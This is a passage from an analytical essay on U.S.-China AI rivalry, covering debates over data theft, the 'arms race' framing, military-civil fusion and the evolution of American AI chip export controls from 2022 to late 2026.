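In his third post Baker described what an adversary might do with stolen data. He recalled meeting the retired admiral John Poindexter in about 2002. Poindexter ran Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme that aimed to find terrorists by looking for patterns in huge amounts of data about people in the United States. Public controversy ended the programme, but Baker thought many governments now wanted something similar.

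Baker expected an adversary to combine data with AI and fast computers to understand how particular people and groups behave. It could then predict how they would react and choose what to show them. It might use faked video, bury important news under useless information, or supply false stories that confirmed what people already believed. He said he didn't know whether AI had played any part in Russia's recent influence campaigns.

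American spies and investigators would also find it harder to work in secret, because a foreign service that knew what normal activity looked like in Washington or Silicon Valley could more easily notice an FBI surveillance team or work out who was meeting an informant.

The evidence that China collects this sort of data is strong. Thibaut reports that the personnel breach affected 22 million people, and that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon later stole phone metadata from at least eight American telecoms companies. A buyer can also get much of it legally. Researchers at Duke University found that data brokers readily sold health and financial data about serving members of the military. Better cybersecurity would not have stopped those sales, and a Justice Department rule restricting some of them came only in December 2024.

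There is less public evidence for the later steps. Thibaut describes disinformation campaigns linked to the Chinese state that used AI-generated presenters, including before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. These campaigns tried to manipulate people with AI, but making a fake newsreader doesn't require stolen files or the ability to predict what a particular viewer will do.

### Why opaque systems might win

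Several technical readers told Baker that he had made AI sound too impressive. One said it was neither artificial nor intelligent, just computer code. Others argued that the algorithms were old and that most of the recent progress came from faster computers and more data. In his fourth post, Baker said he couldn't fully judge these criticisms, but he took them as a warning that agencies might buy "junk AI", such as a tool that works on carefully cleaned data but fails on the messy data they have. He said that before buying any tool, agencies should insist that someone explain how it works and check it for bias.

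Baker thought democracies had other reasons to prefer explainable systems. If an algorithm helps send someone to prison or a driverless car hits a pedestrian, a court will want to know why. He expected some adversaries to use a "black box", a system nobody could explain, as long as they liked the results. They would accept more injustice and accidents, and might advance faster. In a crisis, democracies would face great pressure to use black boxes too. He wanted Americans to debate in advance when this would be acceptable and who would review it afterwards.

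He offered only a hypothetical example of a black box that gave its owner an advantage. The argument is also in some tension with his warning about junk AI, because a government that never asks how its systems work is more likely to buy bad ones. His prediction about pressure on democracies looks better. Pete Hegseth showed a similar willingness to take risks in 2026 when, without waiting for a crisis, he issued an order to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed.

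### Openness as a strength and a weakness

Kania and Baker disagreed less than their proposals suggest. Kania knew that China stole technology, and Baker wanted immigration rules that would attract foreign experts and keep them in the country. But their advice can conflict in practice, because restricting access to a laboratory and investigating its staff make it harder to steal from but also a less attractive place to work. Baker acknowledged that counterintelligence inside the United States inevitably affects the rights of Americans.

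Events since then lend support to both. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare essay, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe AI knowledge as "leaky". In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, but said little about how it had achieved this. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Competitors had learned where to put their effort just from seeing that the approach worked.

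Some of Arbel and Tokson's other examples fit Baker's concerns. The AI company Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, collecting answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Arbel and Tokson also mention a known breach at a major AI company and suspect that others have gone undetected.

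Kania's general point holds up well, since much of this knowledge spread without theft. Her exception for chips also holds up. Arbel and Tokson say that leads have lasted for decades in the most advanced chipmaking equipment, which depends on enormous investment and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. Baker was right that determined rivals would go after AI companies, but distillation doesn't fit his list of assets very well, because the answers it uses come from a product that the company sells to the public.

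### Was it an arms race?

Other writers objected to the idea of an AI race with China. Chris Meserole, a fellow at Brookings, worried about a security dilemma, in which one country arms itself out of caution, its rival takes this as a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) argued that AI made the problem worse because nobody knew how armies would use it or how powerful it would become.

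He considered three policies. Free trade in AI would let each country see what the other could do, but neither trusted the other enough to depend on its technology. Cutting all links would be ruinously expensive and would leave both sides guessing about each other's abilities. He preferred a compromise that allowed fairly free trade in AI applications, restricted the hardware needed to produce them and set up channels for sharing information. He admitted this might be "too clever by half". Like Kania, he singled out hardware, but he had quantum computers and brain-inspired chips in mind.

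Several think tank writers objected to describing U.S.-China competition in AI as a race. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) compared AI to electricity and predicted many overlapping races among many countries. According to HSToday's *China-U.S. Competition on A.I*, Justin Sherman argued that the phrase "arms race" implied that one country would win everything and ignored how closely the American and Chinese industries were connected. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) republished a Foreign Policy article that called the framing "both wrong and counterproductive" but agreed that China's strength in AI was a serious concern. CNAS (2019) noted that an influential Chinese government think tank was also worried about AI arms races and had urged Beijing to avoid them.

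Arbel and Tokson add that the race has no finish line, and that believing it has one encourages companies to neglect safety. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one among companies and one between the superpowers. These claims are compatible, because governments can race each other even if nobody can win.

The harder disagreement is over whether the first country to build human-level AI would stay ahead. Baker thought its lead might be permanent. Arbel and Tokson consider whether an AI system could pull away from its rivals by improving itself, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down, so that others would catch up once their own systems reached the same stage. If Baker is right, the race metaphor is much more reasonable than its critics allow.

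### How far has military-civil fusion gone?

China's military-civil fusion may have made the rivalry worse. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that American officials became more afraid as they found it harder to tell China's civilian companies from its military suppliers. They had once approved exports for civilian use and refused those that would directly help the army. As civilian and military uses became harder to separate, they moved towards restrictions on the whole country, including the chip controls of 2022. Kot warns that a single case can't prove the theory.

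The best public evidence on what military-civil fusion has achieved comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutions with old ties to the military still made up 11 of the 15 biggest winners. But about three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions did. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010.

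So civilian companies do supply the Chinese military with AI, as Kania expected, but how much is harder to say. The notices that gave a price added up to only $535.5 million, and secret contracts are missing from the data. Some of the companies probably have unreported state ties. McFaul and colleagues also can't tell whether fusion policy led these companies to supply the military or whether they would have done so anyway as China's technology industry grew.

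CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* looks at what China's military asked suppliers to build. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests a lot of experimenting. Many were for software to help commanders make decisions, partly because the military sees weaknesses in its officers. Kania had noticed the same interest in 2017. The military was also looking for advanced chips designed in the United States.

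In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that the Chinese military was using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in cyber exercises, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Both companies have released models that anyone can download, which makes this weaker evidence of fusion. The committees also found that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the AI company Zhipu, but did not establish what they discussed.

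The newer suppliers are a practical problem for Washington because most of those in the CSET data were not under American sanctions, and restrictions on the big state-owned arms companies would not apply to them.

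## Why did the United States restrict chip exports to China in October 2022?

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to all of China, so officials no longer had to work out which Chinese buyers supplied the army. A year and a half earlier, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had warned that the United States was losing its lead in chips.

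### What the NSCAI proposed

Congress had asked the commission how the government could advance AI to meet the country's security and defence needs. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, who had set up Project Maven, was vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduced the final report of March 2021, they wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They considered China America's equal in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications.

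They asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research, called it a "modest down payment", and expected the government to spend hundreds of billions in the years ahead. They thought a shortage of skilled people was holding back the national security agencies more than anything else. They proposed an academy to train digital specialists for the government, a civilian reserve, and a better immigration system for highly skilled workers. In 2017, Kania had also put research money and talent first.

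According to NSCAI's *The Final Report*, the commissioners expected autonomous weapons to bring military and perhaps humanitarian benefits. They also wanted the United States to work with both allies and competitors to reduce the strategic risks.

Schmidt and Work worried about chips because the United States no longer made the most advanced ones. A single plant, separated from China by only 110 miles of water, produced the vast majority of them. Schmidt and Work wanted the government to spend perhaps $35 billion on reviving American chipmaking. The commission's goal was for the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead" of potential adversaries. A generation is roughly one step to a more advanced manufacturing process.

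Critics objected to the commission's secrecy and its ties with industry. Its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all sell cloud computing, and the commission wanted the government to make cloud computing more widely available to researchers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for the commission's records in 2019. The government replied that the law on public records did not apply to a body that only gave advice, but a federal judge disagreed, and in 2020 he ruled that the commission had to open its meetings too. Schmidt and Work presented the business members' experience as an advantage because those members knew from their own companies that large organisations could adopt AI. That is a reasonable case for consulting them, but it doesn't justify meeting in private.

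### Why two generations were no longer enough

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. In their Lawfare essay *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls on Technology*, Kannan and Rizvi (2022) treated this speech as the main explanation for the new rule. The money that Schmidt and Work wanted for American factories would help the United States move faster, while export controls would also slow China down.

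The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons in the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and improve autonomous military systems. It also objected to China's use of AI to monitor its own citizens.

The best-documented example was the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military and had used American processors to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. The US government believed China used them for work on nuclear explosives, and had restricted sales to the university in 2015. BIS was less specific about military AI.

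China's military-civil fusion was another reason. Existing controls on what Americans could do abroad generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to a forbidden use, such as a missile programme. BIS argued that fusion made this much harder to know. It therefore based the new controls mostly on what a chip or factory could do, so a seller needed a licence even if the buyer seemed to be an ordinary company.

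The main controls took effect within two weeks, without public consultation. BIS later explained that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

### What the rule restricted

Sending China a chip above certain performance thresholds, or a computer containing one, now required a licence, which BIS said it would normally refuse.

The second set of restrictions covered supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops, or 100 million billion calculations a second, at high precision within 41,600 cubic feet. By Nvidia's published specifications, a little over 5,000 of its A100 chips, which are used for AI and scientific computing, would reach that speed. These restrictions also covered weaker chips if the seller knew they would go into such a machine in China.

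BIS also wanted to stop China from making advanced chips itself. It restricted certain manufacturing machines, mostly ones that deposit very thin layers of metal and other materials on a silicon wafer. American goods of any kind needed a licence if the seller knew they would help develop or make chips at a Chinese factory that produced any of the following:

- **Logic chips**, which do calculations, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with transistors that are not flat.
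- **DRAM**, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below.
- **NAND**, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Factories in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries could hope for a case-by-case decision.

The last part required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before shipping equipment to those factories, helping someone else ship it or servicing it, even if the equipment was otherwise outside American export law. An American engineer, for example, could no longer repair a foreign machine there without a licence. During the consultation that followed, one commenter warned that some engineers might give up their citizenship to keep working in China. BIS replied that it had no authority over immigration, but that anyone considering this shouldn't assume they could return to the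 United States.

### How American law reaches foreign factories

Many advanced chips are made outside the United States, so a ban on shipments from America would not have covered them. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, even if they contain no American parts.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and pays a factory in another country to make it. The factory has to answer three questions before it ships the chip to China:

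1. Is the chip above the performance thresholds?
2. Did someone make it using certain American software or technology, or in a plant where a major piece of equipment came from such technology?
3. Does the factory know that the chip is going to China, or into a computer that is?

If all three answers are yes, the factory needs a licence from Washington.

BIS wrote a similar rule for parts going into Chinese supercomputers. A third version covered a wider range of foreign electronics going to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special licences to receive American goods. The 28 included the national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

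### The A100 and the A800

The 2022 rule restricted chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions, and reach a processing score of at least 4,800. BIS calculated the score by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Counting the bits makes the score comparable between quick, rough calculations and slower, more precise ones.

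The A100 exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. According to Nvidia, it can do 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992. It does half as many on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same score. It therefore narrowly met both thresholds.

A month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a different chip in China, the A800. Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that the A800 exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It otherwise appeared compatible with the A100, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. The slower connection kept the A800 outside the rule, even if its processing score was unchanged and therefore still above 4,800. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia also made a modified version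 of its newer H100 for China.

Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly exchange results. An analyst told Lee that the slower connection was a clear disadvantage for that kind of work. But a year later, BIS concluded that some chips outside the rule could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had restricted.

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap in October 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted any chip designed for data centres that had a processing score of at least 4,800. The law firm Baker McKenzie confirmed that connection speed was no longer a criterion.

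| | A100 | A800 | 2022 threshold | 2023 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 400 | 600 or more | None |
| Processing score | 4,992 | 4,992, if unchanged | 4,800 or more | 4,800 or more |
| Restricted in 2022? | Yes | No | | |
| Restricted after the 2023 revision? | Yes | Yes | | |

A manufacturer might have responded by selling several smaller chips that did the work of one large one. BIS therefore added a second test, performance density, which divides a chip's score by its area. Selling China a data-centre chip with a score of only 1,600 now required a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Slightly weaker chips could still go to China if the seller notified BIS first and BIS did not object.

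The revision also extended the licence requirement to more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, after BIS saw reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. BIS did not yet restrict renting the chips over the internet, but it asked cloud companies for advice on how to regulate this.

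In 2022, BIS described the danger mostly in terms of supercomputers, weapons design and surveillance. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it singled out large general-purpose AI models that might help design weapons or plan military operations.

### Early reactions on Lawfare

Kannan, a law student at Stanford, and Rizvi, a graduate student at Oxford, published their essay on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the essay explains the rule. At the end, they called the rule a "phase shift" in American thinking and doubted that the restrictions would stop at chips, because the Commerce official in charge of export controls had just said he would bet on similar ones in areas such as biotechnology.

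Kannan and Rizvi left open whether the rule would work. They cited an estimate that China bought 75 percent of the world's chips but made only 15 percent, which left it vulnerable to the controls. That dependence could also push China to build its own industry faster, and they asked whether the controls would be a "Sputnik moment", like the Soviet satellite launch that alarmed Americans into spending more on science.

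Lawfare's podcasts covered the subject more quickly. The day before the rule came out, David Priess interviewed Martijn Rasser of CNAS, a former intelligence officer, in *The US, China, and Semiconductors* (2022) about using the foreign direct product rule against Chinese chip buyers. In *Chip Wars*, on 18 October, David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, described massive disruption to China's chip industry and its Western suppliers. He thought the consequences would last for years but were still uncertain.

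Lawfare also carried ChinaTalk, a podcast by Jordan Schneider. In *New Tech Export Controls with Kevin Wolf*, Schneider (2022) asked a former BIS official whether the government could enforce the rule, what it would lose by acting without its allies, and whether keeping China from making chips below 14 nanometres was worth attempting. In a discussion also listed on Lawfare, Schneider and four industry and policy analysts considered how China might get around the controls, how it might retaliate, and whether the controls made war more likely.

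The discussion about the purpose of the controls has aged best, because people who study the policy are still asking what it is supposed to achieve four years after the controls were introduced. In November, Schneider (2022) talked to Emily Weinstein and Tim Hwang of CSET in *Export Controls for AI* about their paper on whether the government's goals were clear. They also discussed how earlier controls had hurt some American industries abroad.

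### The controls in late 2026

The Trump administration has loosened the controls on some chips and tightened them on others. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the A100. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped refusing such sales by default and began reviewing them case by case, subject to security conditions, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

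By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved licences for 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. These included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon has linked both companies to the Chinese military. A House committee published these figures in November, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

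Although sales were approved, few of these chips seem to have reached China. In July the head of BIS told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2026). In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them there.

On 16 November BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips in data centres in other countries. It had first worried about these data centres in 2023. Chip sellers and data centres must now check who owns or controls their customers. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also requires licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a higher risk that buyers would pass the chips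 on. The government was already investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, for possibly diverting restricted chips to China.

### Have the controls worked?

The October 2022 restrictions were aimed at China's weapons, military planning and surveillance, but outsiders can see very little of China's progress in any of these areas. In its policy memo *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that the US government had still not settled what result it wanted from the controls or how to measure success.

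China's civilian AI models are easier to examine. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model that anyone can download was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. This does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows whether Chinese companies would have caught up by now without them.

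The gap also depends on things other than chips. Raschka calculated that the best American open model was about six months behind, although its maker, Amazon, can buy whatever chips it likes. Chinese companies have saved some work by training on American models' answers, a technique called distillation. They also never lost access to American chips entirely, because they could buy the A800 for about a year and use data centres abroad for longer. A small gap could therefore mean that chips matter less than officials thought, or that Chinese companies had enough of them anyway.

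Benchmark scores also measure how good a company's best model is, not how many people or military units can use it. Running a model for millions of users takes a lot of chips, so a shortage could hold China back in ways the scores don't show.

The evidence on chipmaking is mixed too. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made in China, so the controls did not stop Chinese factories from getting below 14 nanometres. But one phone chip is little evidence of how many AI chips those factories can make, or at what cost. Nvidia and AMD applied to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties, which suggests that both expected Chinese buyers to still want American chips in 2026 despite having Chinese alternatives.
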